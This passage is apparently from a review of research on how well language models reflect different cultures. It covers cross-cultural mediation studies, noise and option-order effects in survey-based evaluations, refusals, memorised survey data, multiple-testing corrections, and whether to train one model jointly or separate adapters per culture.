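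Trajectory AUC agreed less with raters' judgments of whether an intervention helped the two speakers understand each other's positions, which is the question that matters most to the speakers. The correlation was 0.37, compared with 0.64 when raters judged whether the intervention would lead someone to see the other's view as "real, legitimate, and equally valid", a phrase from the definition of acceptance. All these raters were reading about invented people and were not part of the conflicts themselves.

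#### Is accepting difference a success?

Lee and colleagues define success as movement from the first three stages towards the last three. This is a sensible aim for an argument about presents, because people can accept a custom as valid without adopting it. Omar can respect Kelly's choice and still prefer the scarf.

But the scale is not neutral between cultures or moral views. It places someone who believes that some values are universal at minimisation, below someone who regards all cultures' values as equally valid. By that standard, defenders of universal human rights and devout believers in one true faith both need to develop further. If a man tells a colleague that women should not work and she says that this is wrong, a mediator could raise its score by persuading her to see his view as equally valid. The limits on deference discussed earlier apply here too, but the score cannot account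 for them.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They warn against using the framework to suppress legitimate disagreement by calling it ethnocentric, and note that an accepting remark may be an attempt to save face or avoid conflict rather than a real change of mind. Cultures differ in how openly people express disagreement, so whether the same words are sincere or merely polite could depend on the speaker.

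### Asking both sides

A better test would have real people from both cultures judge the same answer. The closest study is *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025). The researchers worked with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. They treated Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza as three groups.

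Participants used Hebrew, Arabic or English to write statements and vote on each other's. GPT-4 models combined the most widely supported ideas into short collective statements. Local language experts and representatives of the different sides then reviewed these statements. About 120 people took part in the final joint round, where everyone voted on the same statements.

A statement's score was the lowest share of agreement in any group, which can rank statements differently from an average. Suppose 95% of people in culture A and 50% in culture B accept correcting the manager on the spot, while 68% and 70% accept a private word afterwards. Correction on the spot has the higher average (72.5% against 69%), but the private word has the higher minimum (68% against 50%), so it scores higher. Like the worst-case rule for choosing a default, this score doesn't depend on group size, so a side can't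 gain influence by sending more participants.

Five demands to world leaders, including an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages, had at least 90% agreement in every group. Five messages to people in the region had at least 84%. The lowest figure was for a call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements.

These results show that people on opposing sides of a war can judge the same AI-drafted text and that a simple score can represent them all. They don't show how much the AI contributed, because the researchers didn't compare its drafting with human drafting. The participants had chosen to work for peace and don't represent Israelis or Palestinians in general. Konya and colleagues also warn that scoring by agreement favours bland statements, because vague ones are easier to agree on. A model trained to maximise such a score might learn to write statements with little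 content.

A model can also succeed with one side and fail with the other. In *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans* (Villanueva, Bobinac and colleagues, 2025), 605 people from the United States and four Latin American countries discussed disputed issues with a Llama chatbot in their own languages. Some versions of the chatbot presented arguments on both sides, while others stubbornly defended one opinion. Americans who enjoyed talking to the balanced version tended to show more empathy for other cultures afterwards. Latin Americans showed no such link and were more likely to call the chatbot disrespectful. The effect among Americans was small and indirect. Each person also had a separate conversation, so the two groups weren't judging the same answers.

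For *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025) had 24 people from eight countries judge the same replies. Participants chose the most appropriate of five replies in 48 conversations, such as one in which a boss criticises an employee's work. The five replies had the same content but differed in style, such as directness. From these choices, the researchers calculated a range of acceptable replies for each country. They then tested models on one country at a time, and average accuracy went from 49% for India to 64% for the United States. The ranges could also show which replies suit several countries. For example, if replies 1 to 3 are acceptable in one country and replies 3 to 5 in another, reply 3 suits both. But with only three people per country, the existing ranges are too uncertain for this.

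*KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful way to measure success in live disputes. In the study, 4,061 people from more than 75 countries played buyers and sellers arguing about a basketball shirt, and some were paired with a person from another country. Afterwards, both parties rated the deal, the fairness of the process, whether they had lost face, and their relationship with the other person.

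Hale and colleagues' data also show why it's risky to have a model guess what the parties feel. They used GPT-4o to label the emotions in the messages, then predicted people's satisfaction ratings from the labels. A formula based on American pairs explained 24% of the variation in ratings among other Americans but only 5% among South Africans. Either GPT-4o misread the South Africans' emotions or those emotions related differently to their satisfaction.

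These disputes had no mediator. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) added one to the same scenario and compared GPT-5 with untrained human mediators and with no mediator. GPT-5 reduced negative emotion more than the human mediators did, and there was weaker evidence that it helped the parties find deals that benefited both. But all the human participants lived in the United States, and another model played the buyer, so each dispute had only one party who could be satisfied or offended.

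None of these studies combines a live AI mediator with two human parties from different cultures who both judge its proposal. Researchers could do this by adding an AI mediator to the cross-country pairs in *KODIS* and comparing the results with those from a human mediator and from no mediator. They could report the less satisfied party's rating as well as the average. Both parties should give their ratings privately, because someone who accepts a proposal in the conversation may only be avoiding an argument.

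## Checking that a measured difference is more than noise

The models that Liu and colleagues tested scored 0.03 higher on average for Japan than for China when prompted in English. A researcher should check whether this gap persists under small changes to the test before concluding that the models suit Japan better. The usual checks, roughly in order of increasing effort, are to repeat the question, reword the prompt, reorder the answer options, count the refusals, change the survey, and compare the answers with free text.

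### Repeating and rewording the question

When Nguyen and Ahmad placed models on the cultural map, they asked each of its ten questions ten times with the same prompt to measure how much chance affects the answer. They also used 30 prompts, combining three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen". The friendly tone invited the model to share its honest thoughts, the combative tone told it to answer directly, and the neutral tone did neither.

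For every model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio,

(spread over repeats + spread over prompts) ÷ spread between models,

where each spread is a standard deviation and the last one covers the 12 models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means that the noise in one model's answers exceeds the typical difference between models. Mistral 7B, for example, rated the importance of God from 1 to 10. Its answers had a standard deviation of 2.26 over repeats and 3.74 over prompts, while the models' averages had one of 1.90. The ratio is (2.26 + 3.74) ÷ 1.90 = 3.16, so a single answer from Mistral is almost useless for telling it apart from the other models.

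The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs that had enough answers, and exceeded 2 for 14 of them. Larger models were not always steadier. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, while the smaller GPT-4o mini's exceeded 1 on only two.

Changing the tone alone moved Mistral 7B by 2.41 units on the map, the largest shift of any model, but moved Qwen2.5 3B by only 0.11. The models' general tilt towards self-expression remained, and the friendly and combative tones on average strengthened it. The models' exact positions are much less trustworthy than this general tilt. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which share a developer and model family, were 3.05 units apart, more than GPT-4o's average distance from a country in the study by Tao and colleagues.

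#### A weakness of the ratio

The "signal" in this ratio is the spread between models, which is a poor measure of culture. Suppose every model's answers vary by 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. If the models' averages have a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 0.3 and every model passes. If the models are more alike and their averages have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and every model fails. Yet the answers are equally steady in both cases, and could easily distinguish a country that averages 3 from one that averages 8. A panel of models can therefore fail just because the models are similar, and adding one model that differs sharply from the rest can make the others pass.

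Repeating a test with another leading model is a weak check on the first result, because the strongest current models resemble each other. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen models' estimates of public opinion with real survey results. The two best models' estimates were closer to each other (an average squared distance of 0.011) than to the real figures (0.028 and 0.031). When the best model was wrong by more than five percentage points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

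A model can also be unstable despite a low ratio. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how justifiable homosexuality is, its answer to 25 of 29 rewordings differed from its answer to the original prompt. Its ratio was still only 0.57 because the models disagreed so widely on this question.

The ratio describes a single answer, and an average over many prompts varies less. Mistral answered the question about God under 18 of the 30 prompts. If those answers were independent, their average would have a standard error of 3.74 ÷ √18, or 0.88 points, which is still large but less than a quarter of the original spread. Averaging over ten prompts with the same tone would not remove the effect of that tone, so researchers need to vary the tone as well as the wording.

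### Reordering and adding options

Before claiming that a model is closer to one country than another, a researcher should compare the noise with the differences between countries. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) did this with 180 four-option questions from the collection by Durmus and colleagues, using answers from 15 countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, about a third of the step between adjacent options.

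Researchers listed the options in ascending or descending order and asked five models to reply with either the number or the text of an option. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114. Reordering the options could therefore shift them by more than a typical difference between countries.

The order of the answer options can also change which country a model seems to match best. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) asked five models the ten map questions, using personas from Germany, Bangladesh and the United States, and gave partial credit for near misses. GPT-4o scored 85.0% for Bangladesh and 75.0% for Germany with the options in their usual order, but 61.9% and 75.2% with the order reversed.

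The order of the answer options can also affect studies of training. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measured how a model's agreement score changed with the mixture of opinion texts used to train it. In most cases, reversing the options also reversed the direction of the change. A researcher who tested only one order could therefore report that a mixture strengthened a value when the other order would have suggested the opposite.

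Adding a neutral option can make a measured preference disappear. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality, based on forced choices between two outcomes. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the same 11 countries in pairs. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but chose "No preference" every time on a five-point scale. The model may still be biased, since developers may have trained it to give the neutral answer whenever one is available. But a ranking of countries from forced choices may be a poor guide to what the model does when it can decline to choose.

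Khan and colleagues found similar instability in a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in opposite cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models' ratings showed which letters they preferred. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the preferences on three of six cultural dimensions, and so did changing the model's role between hiring manager, applicant and career coach. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because a manager and an applicant want different things from a letter.

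The five models date from 2024. In late 2026, however, Bang and colleagues reported that when they asked models to estimate the percentage of people choosing each option, rewording the request changed the models' accuracy only slightly. A model's estimates of public opinion may well be steadier than the answers it gives as its own.

### Counting refusals

A refusal is easy to overlook because it leaves no number to analyse. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT 7B never answered the question on national pride. Treating a refusal as zero variation would make such a model look perfectly consistent, so Nguyen and Ahmad excluded these model-question pairs, although excluding a question changes what the score measures.

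More sampling can show whether a model refuses a question consistently. Nguyen and Ahmad ran the 30 prompts on AceGPT and Llama at a temperature of 0. When they repeated one prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, AceGPT answered the national pride question five times and Llama rated homosexuality three times.

Rewording a question to avoid refusals can increase noise relative to signal. Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT sometimes refused the original question about how important God is. The median noise-to-signal ratio for this question was 1.45 with the new wording and fell to 0.95 when they restored the original.

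Refusal rates can also depend on the country in the prompt. When Kabir and colleagues let models answer freely, 7% of replies for the United States and 5.25% for Germany took no scorable position, compared with none for Bangladesh. They suggest that replies such as calling faith a private matter accurately reflect secular societies. Such replies could also result, at least partly, from developers training models not to take sides. Either way, dropping them leaves more questions for Bangladesh than for the United States, so researchers should report the number of refusals for each country.

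### Changing the survey

A model that matches a country on one set of questions may not match it on another. Khan and colleagues use the term "extrapolability" for the assumption that it will. They tested this assumption with a 24-question survey based on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's work. The survey scores countries on six dimensions, including individualism and attitudes to unequal power, and models answered it for 65 countries. Khan and colleagues sorted the countries into clusters using all six dimensions, then tried to recover the same clusters from fewer dimensions.

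With only one or two of Hofstede's six dimensions, the match to the original clusters was close to chance. It became strong only with most of the dimensions, which is partly inevitable because five of the six contain most of the information that defined those clusters. Human survey scores showed the same pattern, so the difficulty comes from culture, or from Hofstede's dimensions, at least as much as from language models. Each model also answered for only a fifth of the countries, so differences between models may have affected the clusters. The result is still a good reason not to infer a model's answers about authority from its answers about religion.

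Khan and colleagues also tested steerability, meaning whether a persona prompt reliably makes a model answer like the people of a given country. They divided the average distance between the models' answers and each country's answers by the average distance between countries. The ratio was 6.14 with a persona prompt adapted from AlKhamissi and colleagues, and 1.94 with an automatically optimised prompt that included example answers. With both prompts, a country's answers were closer on average to another country's than to a model's.

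The comparison may make the models look worse than they are. If the human figures are national averages, which are rarely at the ends of a scale, a model that picks one option will be some distance from every country even if it picks the most common answer. The finding is also compatible with the improvement Tao and colleagues saw from persona prompts, because a prompt can bring a model closer to a country but still leave it further away than the country's neighbours are.

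### Comparing answers with free text

Users rarely ask a chat model to choose a number from 1 to 4, so Kabir and colleagues compared multiple-choice answers with two kinds of free-text answers. One prompt told the model to take a clear stance, and the other encouraged it to express itself freely. GPT-4o then matched each free-text reply to a survey option. In a sample of 200 replies, its choices agreed with those of two of the researchers 95.7% of the time.

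Averaging their published English-language scores over the 15 combinations of model and country gives:

| Format | Average score | Combinations in which it scored highest |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 66.8% | 2 |
| Multiple choice, order reversed | 66.3% | 3 |
| Free text, clear stance | 68.9% | 4 |
| Free text, unconstrained | 70.3% | 6 |

Unconstrained text can match a culture better than multiple choice, but its average advantage is only 3.4 points. That came mostly from the United States, where the advantage was 8.3 points. For Bangladesh, unconstrained text did slightly worse. With ten questions, changing one answer can move a score by up to ten points.

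The format also changed how the countries ranked. DeepSeek-R1 matched Germany better than Bangladesh on multiple choice (89.4% against 78.2%), but matched Bangladesh better in unconstrained text (81.9% against 75.0%). A claim about which of the two countries this model matches better therefore needs to name the format.

Free text can also confirm a finding from questionnaires. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) compared story morals written by people from 14 combinations of language and culture with morals written by models. The models' morals were close in meaning to the human ones, and human judges preferred them, but they varied much less across languages and relied on a narrower set of widely shared values. Eriksson and colleagues found a similar compression in numerical ratings, so the compression is unlikely to be just a side effect of rating scales.

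### Whether a question means the same in each country

These checks all concern the model, but the human answers can mislead too. Suppose people in two countries are equally religious, but everyone in the second rates God's importance a point higher out of politeness. The national averages might be 6 and 7. A model that answers 7 would seem to share the second country's values rather than the first's, although the two countries have the same values.

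Survey researchers call the missing property measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in every group. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* describes three levels. The weakest level requires the same group of questions to measure one underlying value in every country. The next also requires a given change in that value to change the answers by the same amount in every country. The strictest requires people with the same underlying value to give the same answers on average wherever they live. Comparing national averages normally requires the strictest level, which the example of the two equally religious countries violates.

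Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, found little evidence that people's answers form a consistent set of values along either of the cultural map's two axes. Welzel's revised axes did better, but even those values were not very comparable outside a few rich democracies. If Alemán and Woods are right, a model's distance from a country may be meaningful for Sweden but not for Jordan.

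In the same issue of the journal, Welzel and Inglehart defended their approach in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016). They argued that answers can form a meaningful pattern among countries even if they form none among individuals, and that the real test of a measure is whether it predicts things outside the survey. In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues responded to a later version of this argument and called several of its key points conceptually and statistically incorrect.

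Even if Welzel and Inglehart are right about countries, their defence doesn't extend easily to language models. A country's position on the map can predict, for example, how democratic its institutions are. A model has no institutions, so no comparable outside evidence supports its position. Invariance matters less if a researcher only wants to predict which answers people in Jordan will choose, but it is essential if the researcher goes on to make claims about shared values from matching answers.

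Questions about democracy can mean different things to people in different countries. The sixth round of the WVS asked people in 60 countries which features are essential to democracy. Questions about features such as free elections came fairly close to passing the invariance tests, and a method that tolerates small differences still produced usable national averages. Those about army rule or religious control of the law, among others, failed even the weakest test. Pothugunta and Lalor included both kinds of question in their political culture domain, so some of the differences they found in that domain may come from differences in what people understand by democracy.

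### Memorised survey results

Public online catalogues list the percentage of each country's WVS respondents who chose each answer. A model trained on those pages could reproduce Germany's figures without being able to predict German opinion on anything new.

Bang and colleagues measure accuracy in a way that makes it easier to tell whether a difference is more than noise. They divide the average variance of one person's answer by the model's average squared error, and call the result the number of respondents the model is worth. A model worth 23 respondents is about as accurate as a random sample of 23 people. On a yes-or-no question with a 60–40 split, its typical error would be about 10 percentage points.

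Across 961 questions from seven survey programmes, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, was worth a sample of 23 respondents. On the 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely cited American survey, it was worth 345, which would mean an error of 2.6 points on the same yes-or-no question. On the other six programmes it was worth between 13 and 79. Bang and colleagues see the General Social Survey result as a possible sign of memorisation.

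They then used 250 poll questions from October and November 2026, after all sixteen models had finished training. The models were worth between 7 and 49 respondents, and their ranking was almost the same as before, with a correlation of 0.98. Memorisation therefore can't explain most of the differences between models, though it may still inflate scores on famous surveys. The study included the collection by Durmus and colleagues, which contains WVS questions, but didn't report a separate result for the WVS.

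When no new survey is available, a model's errors can suggest whether it memorised an existing one. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) argues that a model that had memorised a survey would get each country's figure almost exactly right. The study therefore removed or altered information in the prompts to see whether the predictions depended on it. This can detect exact recall, but a model that had partly memorised a table could still pass.

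### Many domains and few countries

Another problem is that comparisons between single-culture and multi-culture countries often cover many domains but only a few countries. Pothugunta and Lalor calculated a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two kinds of country did not really differ, for each of their 12 domains. Three domains had p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 for whether the models' consensus matched people's.

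To adjust for the number of tests, they used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false positives to an average of at most 5% of the results that a researcher calls significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank:

| Domain | p | Rank | p × 12 ÷ rank | Corrected value, q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.012 | 1 | 0.144 | 0.132 |
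| Political culture | 0.022 | 2 | 0.132 | 0.132 |
| Migration | 0.047 | 3 | 0.188 | 0.188 |

A domain's q is the lowest product at its own rank or any later one, so security also gets 0.132. None of the three values is below 0.05 after correction.

Whether a difference is significant can depend on which tests are corrected together. Pothugunta and Lalor corrected the 12 tests of consensus separately from the 12 tests of variance explained (VE). Only the VE difference for well-being was significant, with a p-value of 0.003 before correction and 0.003 × 12 = 0.036 after. If they had corrected all 24 tests together, the corrected p-value would have been 0.003 × 24 = 0.072, and no result would have been significant.

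#### How large a difference must be

Let s be the standard deviation of the scores among the countries of each kind. The standard error of the difference between two averages of five countries is

s × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 0.63s.

With ten countries in total, a difference must be at least 2.31 standard errors, or 1.46s, to reach p < 0.05 in a single test. The test would miss a real difference of that size about half the time. To have an 80% chance of being detected, a real difference must be about 2s.

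On security, the published figures imply that s was about 0.19, so the smallest significant gap in a single test would be 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. If only one of the 12 domains stood out, its p-value would have to be below 0.05 ÷ 12, or 0.0042, which requires a gap of at least 0.48. The observed gap of 0.40 is therefore significant in a single test but not after correction.

More countries would help a great deal:

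| Countries of each kind | Smallest significant gap, one test | Smallest significant gap, one domain standing out among 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5s | 2.5s |
| 10 | 0.9s | 1.5s |
| 20 | 0.6s | 1.0s |
| 30 | 0.5s | 0.8s |

Adding respondents, prompts or models would help much less, because most of the spread probably comes from real differences between countries. Researchers could also use the ethnic fractionalization index itself instead of sorting countries into two kinds. Across the roughly 65 countries in the seventh WVS, a correlation of about 0.24 between the index and a model's score would be significant in a single test, and one of about 0.35 would pass the stricter threshold for 12 domains. These figures assume that the countries are independent, but neighbouring countries often share a language, a religion and much of their history, so the real thresholds would be higher.

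## Training one model for several cultures, or one for each

A developer whose model serves some cultures badly can add the user's country, and perhaps some facts about it, to the prompt without changing the model. The developer can also train the model further, either jointly on data from all the cultures or with a separate adapter for each one. An adapter is a small set of added parameters trained for one task while the main model stays fixed. Separate adapters also need a router, which identifies the culture a message belongs to and loads the matching adapter.

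Prompting, joint training and routing between adapters need different information about the user. Prompting works only if somebody supplies the user's country, and often other details too. A jointly trained model needs a cue that separates the cultures, such as a country's name or a language. Without one, two countries' different answers to the same question become contradictory training examples, and the model can only learn a single default that cannot match both. A router selects one culture's adapter before the model answers. The user may therefore get an adapter for the wrong culture, and if two colleagues from different countries share a conversation, no single adapter suits both.

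### How far prompting goes

In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) tested seven small models on about 2,600 stories about etiquette in 75 countries. In one story, a woman in Britain texts a friend before visiting and asks when she should leave. For each story, the model has to say whether the behaviour follows local norms, breaks them or does neither.

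Without being told the relevant norm, the models were right 43% to 51% of the time, compared with 36% for always answering yes. When the prompt stated the norm, accuracy rose to between 64% and 71%. But such a prompt supplies most of the cultural knowledge the task requires, and a developer would need a way to find the right norm for each request.

Ki and colleagues then had pairs of models criticise each other's answers and had a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, settle disagreements. The best pair reached 80.4%. Gemma scored 79.2% alone and 80.1% after reviewing its own answers, so debate mainly helped small models match a larger one.

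On survey questions, prompting can also work about as well as training. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* describes CultureSPA, a method that trains a model on its own answers. Before this training, Llama 3 8B scored an average of 66.22 out of 100 when told to answer as a person from each of 18 countries. Telling it to think first about how each country's culture differs from others raised the score to 67.50. The trained model scored 67.29 with the simpler prompt. The highest score, 69.11, came from combining training with a prompt that also included similar survey questions and the country's real answers.

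The effect of a prompt varies greatly by task. In *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a long prompt based on anthropological methods. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's score for detecting offensive Arabic from 38.7 to 76.2, higher than any of the trained versions. But on true-or-false questions about five countries, the same prompt lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score for four.

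### Comparing joint and separate training

Cross-culture interference occurs when training the same parameters on data from other cultures makes a model match one culture less well. Using a separate adapter for each culture would prevent this, so the case for separate adapters depends partly on how large the interference is. Four studies have directly compared shared and separate training.

Zhang and colleagues developed CultureManager, which gives each culture its own adapter. Before testing it, they compared training one model for all cultures with training one for each, using two simpler methods. The first method trained Llama 3.1 8B on people's answers to 50 WVS questions. The second added variants of those questions, giving about 1,000 examples per culture. They tested the models on ten tasks, such as detecting hate speech or spam, with two tasks each for Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Spanish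 and Turkish culture. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the offending texts and rarely flags harmless ones.

*From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also trained models on expanded WVS data for ten cultures, and tested them on 68,607 texts labelled for offensiveness. Both studies tested whether survey answers about values help a model recognise what a culture finds offensive. Neither tested whether a model's answers match a population's, which would be a much more direct use of the survey data.

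CultureSPA used WVS questions for testing, but its training data came from Llama 3 8B itself, which answered thousands of generated questions with and without a named culture. CultureSPA kept the 62,127 cases where naming the culture changed the answer.

In *CoCoA*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to prefer local foods, names and places only when the context calls for them. For example, a model should prefer the Korean drink sikhye to espresso after "A representative Korean dessert drink", but have no preference after "Alone at home, drinking". The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model favours the Western item, so the target is 0 when there is a cultural cue and 50 when there is none. Each training step used the same pair of items in both kinds of context, so that the model could not succeed by favouring the local item everywhere.

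| Study | Test | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, survey answers | F1, five cultures | 43.5 | 39.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, expanded data | F1, five cultures | 47.9 | 50.2 |
| Adilazuarda and colleagues, base Llama | F1, ten cultures | 27.2 | 27.4 |
| Adilazuarda and colleagues, chat Llama | F1, ten cultures | 28.0 | 34.6 |
| CultureSPA | Survey match, 18 countries | 66.75 | 67.29 |
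| Lee and colleagues, with a cue | Bias, ten language settings (target 0) | 15.2 | 17.2 |
| Lee and colleagues, without a cue | Bias, ten language settings (target 50) | 50.3 | 56.2 |

Joint training did at least as well on average as training a separate model for each culture in four of the seven rows, so interference is not a general rule. The averages hide losses for particular cultures. Joint training left the base Llama's average almost unchanged, but five cultures gained and five lost. Its score for Arabic rose from 17.2 to 33.4, and its score for Greek fell from 36.1 to 15.1. The chat version improved for nine of the ten cultures, all except Greek.

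### Why the results disagree

Chance accounts for some of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained each version five times, and the scores often varied widely between runs. With plain survey answers, pooling lowered the average score for every culture except Chinese. But scores changed by more than three points on only three of the ten tasks: abusive language in Turkish (down 14.7), offensive language in Arabic (down 10.4) and stereotypes in Spanish (down 7.0). These three drops were large compared with the variation between runs.

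With the expanded data, pooling raised the average for Arabic, Bengali and Chinese and lowered it for Spanish and Turkish. The Chinese average rose by 4.7 points because gender-bias detection improved by 18.6 points, but the pooled scores on that task had a standard deviation of 14.6 across runs. Chinese spam detection fell steadily by 9.3 points. Pooling also caused clear losses on Turkish spam and Spanish stereotypes, and its only clear gain was on Bengali threats. The individual tasks therefore show interference more clearly than the averages do, although it is debatable whether recognising spam has much to do with culture.

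The studies also differ in whether their prompts specify the culture. CultureSPA names the country in every prompt, in both training and testing, so a joint model can distinguish between the countries. In their F1 tests, Zhang and colleagues asked only whether a sentence contained, for example, hate speech, so the pooled model had to infer the relevant culture from the text, mainly from its language.

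Pooling ten cultures also gives one adapter ten times as many examples, which may simply teach it to answer in the required format. Adilazuarda and colleagues found that 21.2% of the chat Llama's replies were invalid before training and 10.8% after separate training. Some of the benefit of training on survey data therefore comes from giving valid answers rather than from learning values.

CultureSPA's results suggest that examples from a country itself help more than a larger number from other countries. With all the data, each country's adapter had about 3,450 examples on average, and the adapters together scored 66.75. A joint model trained on a fifth of the data had about 12,400 examples, only about 690 of them from any one country, and scored 65.52. The joint model outscored the adapters only when it had more data from every country. However, all these differences are small, and the paper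 reports its averages without a measure of spread.

The cultures in CoCoA hardly conflict, because every training pair contrasts a local item with a Western one, so all ten language settings push the model in the same direction. A joint adapter can succeed by learning to favour non-Western items when the context mentions a non-Western culture, without learning to tell Korean customs from Japanese ones. The joint adapter lowered the bias score from 36.4 to 17.2, which is 91% of the reduction that separate adapters achieved. This result is encouraging for joint training, but it comes from an easy version of the problem. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test several non-Western cultures against each other.

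Without a cue, the joint adapter overshot the target of 50 by 6.2 points, towards Western items. More than half of this overshoot comes from the training settings. The researchers had adjusted these settings for four of the ten separate adapters, and without the adjustments the separate adapters also overshot, averaging 53.5. The remaining 2.7 points could be due to interference or chance, since the two averages have standard errors of 1.4 and 1.7.

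The researchers chose 50 as the target. Someone who writes in Korean about drinking alone at home is probably in Korea, where a local drink may well be more likely than a Western one. The untrained model's score of 43.4, a slight preference for local items, might therefore be closer to what people would say, but no survey of people shows whether it is.

### Adapters and routers in practice

Separate training makes sense only if each adapter is the best one for its own culture. Adilazuarda and colleagues checked this by testing every adapter on every culture. For the chat Llama trained on survey data, only the Chinese and Spanish adapters beat the others on their own culture's texts. The Spanish adapter, trained on answers from Argentina and Mexico, was the best of the ten for eight cultures, including Arabic, Bengali and German. On Arabic texts, the Arabic adapter's score was only 42% of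 the Spanish adapter's, so a router that sent Arabic texts to the Arabic adapter would have done much worse than one that used the Spanish adapter.

The most likely reason is that the adapters learned more about answering questions than about cultures, and the Spanish one happened to learn it best. CultureManager is designed to avoid this by using different training data. It searches the web for material about a culture and uses GPT-4o to turn that material into examples in the task's format. With these adapters, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 54.9 over the five cultures, compared with 47.9 for separate adapters trained on expanded survey data. Both versions kept the cultures separate, so the gain comes from the data.

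Zhang and colleagues also pooled CultureManager's own data from all five cultures, and report that this lowered scores more than pooling survey data did. They attribute the larger drop to the variety of tasks in the data. Training one adapter on Arabic hate speech and Turkish spam mixes tasks as well as cultures, so this comparison can't show how much of the drop comes from mixing cultures.

CultureManager's router is the main model itself, prompted to choose the most relevant culture from a list that includes "Others". If it chooses "Others", it uses no adapter. It chose correctly more than 95% of the time on most tasks, but less often on spam. However, the five cultures in the main test each have a different language, so recognising the language was nearly enough. A service for both Spain and Mexico would be a harder test. Zhang and colleagues also left out tasks that involve several cultures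 at once, such as translation.

The advantage of trained adapters over prompting may depend on model size. With Llama 3.3 70B, CultureManager averaged 67.6 on the two Arabic tasks, and prompting alone averaged 67.2. On the Bengali tasks, CultureManager averaged 50.7, while prompting averaged 18.2, well below the unprompted model's 33.0. Adapters may therefore help most with cultures that the main model learned least about in training.

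#### Labelling the data instead of dividing it

A joint model can also learn to act as its own router. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label training examples by type of cultural content, location, language, subject and task. They added these labels to the prompts and to the start of the replies, but removed many at random so that the joint model would learn to supply missing ones.

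A model with 3.35 billion parameters scored 73.4% on the etiquette stories when trained with labels, and 65.4% when trained on the same data without them. The labels lowered accuracy on BLEnD, the test of everyday knowledge, by one point and left mathematics unchanged. They also covered subject and task, so the etiquette gain may not come from the cultural labels. In a separate experiment on a finished chat model, further training on only the culturally relevant examples, rather than all of them, raised the etiquette score by 0.2 points and lowered the mathematics score by 5.

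### When a closer match means less variety

All of these comparisons measure whether a model matches a culture better after training. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026), by a different team from CultureManager's, also measured whether a trained model still gives different answers to people from different cultures. It calls the loss of this variety cultural flattening.

Zhang and colleagues used 31 World Values Survey questions and 14 countries, including Nigeria, Jordan, China, Bolivia and the United States. Their persona prompts described real respondents in the same detail as those of AlKhamissi and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues trained six models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, each on all 14 countries together, using the answers of 20 people per country. They then tested each model on 80 other people per country, using the same questions.

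Both of their scores depend on S, the similarity between two answers, a and b. With n ordered options, S is the usual partial-credit score, 1 − |a − b| ÷ (n − 1). With unordered options, it is 1 if the answers are the same and 0 if they differ. The two scores, multiplied by 100, are

alignment = average of S(model's answer for a persona, that person's real answer)

diversity = average of 1 − S(model's answer for one persona, model's answer for a persona from another country).

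Training raised alignment for every model, by between 1.7 points for Gemma 2 and 11.9 for Mistral. Diversity fell sharply. The table also shows how often a model chose the most common human answer, and how many different options it used per question across all the personas:

| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after | Most common answer, before | Most common answer, after | Options before | Options after |
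|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 40.9% | 47.6% | 2.48 | 1.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 40.8% | 57.7% | 2.06 | 1.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 41.6% | 56.5% | 2.31 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 40.6% | 55.6% | 2.66 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 38.5% | 52.3% | 2.39 | 1.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 40.2% | 54.8% | 2.64 | 1.19 |

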